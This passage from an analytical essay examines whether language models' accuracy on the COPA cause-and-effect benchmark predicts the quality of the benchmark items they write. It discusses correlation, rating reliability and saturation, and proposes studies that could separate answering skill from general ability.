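Differences in yield come mostly from the validity rates, and writing a valid item takes much the same ability as answering one. Much of the 0.93 correlation is unsurprising, because models that can recognize a correct answer are better at supplying one, so the higher figure is not a better estimate of the same relation.

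A more useful test for the standards beyond a correct key is whether accuracy still predicts the acceptance rate among models with similar validity rates. The validity rate has a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and 0.75 with the acceptance rate. Holding the validity rate constant reduces the correlation between accuracy and the acceptance rate from 0.76 to 0.33, with an interval of roughly −0.40 to 0.80. The study therefore offers little evidence that accuracy helps predict whether items meet the author's further standards once the validity rate is known. The result would be the same if answering skill improved both validity and acceptance, so it doesn't rule out a causal link.

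The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. Comparing very weak models with very strong ones tends to produce a high correlation between almost any two tasks, because the models rank in much the same order on both. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

The COPA models range from 53% to 98% accuracy, but the 0.76 correlation does not come mainly from the gap between those that can do the task and those that can't. Among the seven models above 80%, the rank correlation is 0.75, almost the same as for all eleven, though seven models are too few to rule out a correlation of zero. Among the other four, the acceptance rate falls from 53% to 47% as accuracy rises from 53% to 66%, a difference well within chance.

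The relation between writing quality and accuracy cannot be measured among models that score near 100%. If two models score about 99% on 500 items, a difference of fewer than about six items could easily be due to chance. The correlation between accuracy ranking and writing quality among such models would therefore tend toward zero, even if the most accurate models really were the best writers.

Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks on which the best model beat the median model by less than 5 percentage points. COPA passes this test for the 2024 study, where the gap was 13 points, but would almost certainly fail it for current models. Many other benchmarks would too, since *One Capability or Many?* cites a finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated.

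### Unreliable ratings

Random error in either score usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard formula is

expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of the variation between models that reflects lasting differences. (The formula is for ordinary correlations and holds only approximately for ranks.)

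COPA accuracy is very reliable for these models, at about 0.99, because each answered 500 items and their scores differ widely. The acceptance rates are another matter. The chi-squared statistic for the differences between them was 15.0, and chance alone would produce about 10. Only about a third of the variation therefore seems to be real. With a reliability of 0.33, even a perfect relation would on average appear as

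1 × √(0.99 × 0.33) = 0.57

The observed 0.76 is higher than that. The true reliability of the acceptance rates may be higher than this estimate, which is very rough with only eleven models. Alternatively, chance errors may have lined up with accuracy, in which case new items from the same models would probably give a lower coefficient.

Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse to argue that the true correlation must be higher than the observed one. Here that would give a correlation of 0.76 / 0.57 = 1.3, which is impossible. Correcting the COPA figure upward isn't justified until someone has measured the reliability of the acceptance rates directly, with new items and repeated verdicts.

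Henniger and Poesia, for example, measured the reliability of their ratings by running their whole tournament three times and comparing the rankings. They found a reliability of 0.98 for the overall ratings, and could therefore say that noise had lowered the ratings' correlations with other benchmarks by at most 0.01.

### From many models to one model or one item

A correlation across models need not hold within any one of them, so it doesn't show whether a model writes its best items on the subjects it answers most accurately. Falcon-7B did no better than chance on its own valid items, yet the author accepted half of them.

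Answering that question requires data on individual items from a single model. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports such data for a related skill, judging the steps of a solution. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-5 assessed solutions correctly for 70.5% of the problems it could solve and 24.6% of those it couldn't. Even this difference doesn't prove that solving a problem helps a model assess solutions to it, because a difficult problem may make both tasks harder.

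Nor does the correlation predict what happens when one model gets better at answering. Henniger and Poesia tested two models at both high and low reasoning effort:

| Model | Puzzles solved, low effort | Puzzles solved, high effort | Rounds won as writer, low effort | Rounds won as writer, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 97.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 92.0% | 12.3% | 16.9% |

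Both models gained 6 to 8 percentage points as solvers. As a writer, GPT-5.5 won four times as many rounds as before, while Claude won about a third more. The solving gains alone could not have predicted this difference.

### What the result supports

The COPA result does support a rough prediction about the models in the study. Among the 55 possible pairs of the eleven models, the model with the higher COPA score had the higher acceptance rate in 40 pairs and the lower one in 14, and one pair was tied. Choosing between two of these models by COPA score alone would therefore have picked the one with the higher acceptance rate about three times in four. The model with the higher COPA score also had the higher yield in 49 of the 55 pairs.

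This is useful to a benchmark builder who wants an easy way to decide which models to try first. How far it extends to other models is uncertain, and the scores no longer help in choosing among models that have saturated COPA.

General ability could produce the same correlation, so the result doesn't show that answering and writing items share a mechanism. It also doesn't show that the models that wrote better items understand COPA's authoring standards. Each model saw three good items before writing its own, and it could have copied their typical features, such as ordinary events and closely related alternatives, without understanding why the authors wanted them. The verdicts apply only to the finished items, so they can't distinguish imitation from understanding.

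A correlation between writing quality and accuracy especially doesn't justify skipping expert review. Llama 2 70B had the highest accuracy, at 97.6%, but the author rejected 53 of its 138 valid items. If a benchmark builder had relied on that accuracy and kept all 138, more than a third of the new benchmark would have been items the author rejected.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

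The most direct next step is to measure general ability and adjust for it, which would require the models' scores on several benchmarks unrelated to cause and effect. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main component that all the benchmarks share, then analyzing what remains. They have released their 53 models' answers and scores, so researchers could have many of the same models write items and would need to collect only the new verdicts.

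The main obstacle is the small number of models. A study would need a little over 30 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5, and about 90 to detect one of 0.3. The 53 models come from 31 families, so they provide less evidence than 53 independent models would.

The method of adjustment can also change the result. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a study of errors that models share, adjusted one correlation for capability in three ways. A linear adjustment gave −0.08, with an interval that included zero, while a rank-based adjustment gave −0.15, with an interval that excluded zero. Researchers should therefore choose the method before they see the results.

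An experiment would be stronger evidence than any adjustment. Researchers could train a model only to answer questions and have experts compare the items it writes before and after training. Pratt and colleagues did the reverse, training a model to write questions and then testing its answers. Their solvers were no stronger than the model, and the model supplied its own reference answers, so the gains can't have come from a stronger model.

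Training a model to answer questions also exposes it to well-written items, which could themselves improve its writing. A good design would train three copies of the same model. One would answer cause-and-effect questions and receive feedback, another would read the same questions without answering them, and the third would practice an unrelated task. If only the first copy wrote more acceptable items afterward, the improvement would have come from learning to answer.

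In either kind of study, several experts should judge the items blind, and researchers should calculate the correlation separately for each expert. If the correlation were 0.8 with one COPA author's verdicts and 0.2 with another's, the original result would have depended heavily on who judged.

Finally, researchers could have the same models answer and write items for several unsaturated benchmarks, such as ones on cause and effect, mathematics and law. They could then test whether a model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts the quality of the items it writes for that benchmark better than the quality of those it writes for the others. Desai and colleagues draw on a similar crossed design from psychology, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959.

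| Study | Expected result if answering skill itself improves writing | Expected result if general ability explains the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for general ability | A clear correlation remains | Little or no correlation remains |
| Train copies of one model | The copy that practices answering improves most as a writer | Practice at answering brings no special gain in writing |
| Cross several benchmarks | Accuracy best predicts writing for the same benchmark | Accuracy on any of the benchmarks predicts writing about equally well |
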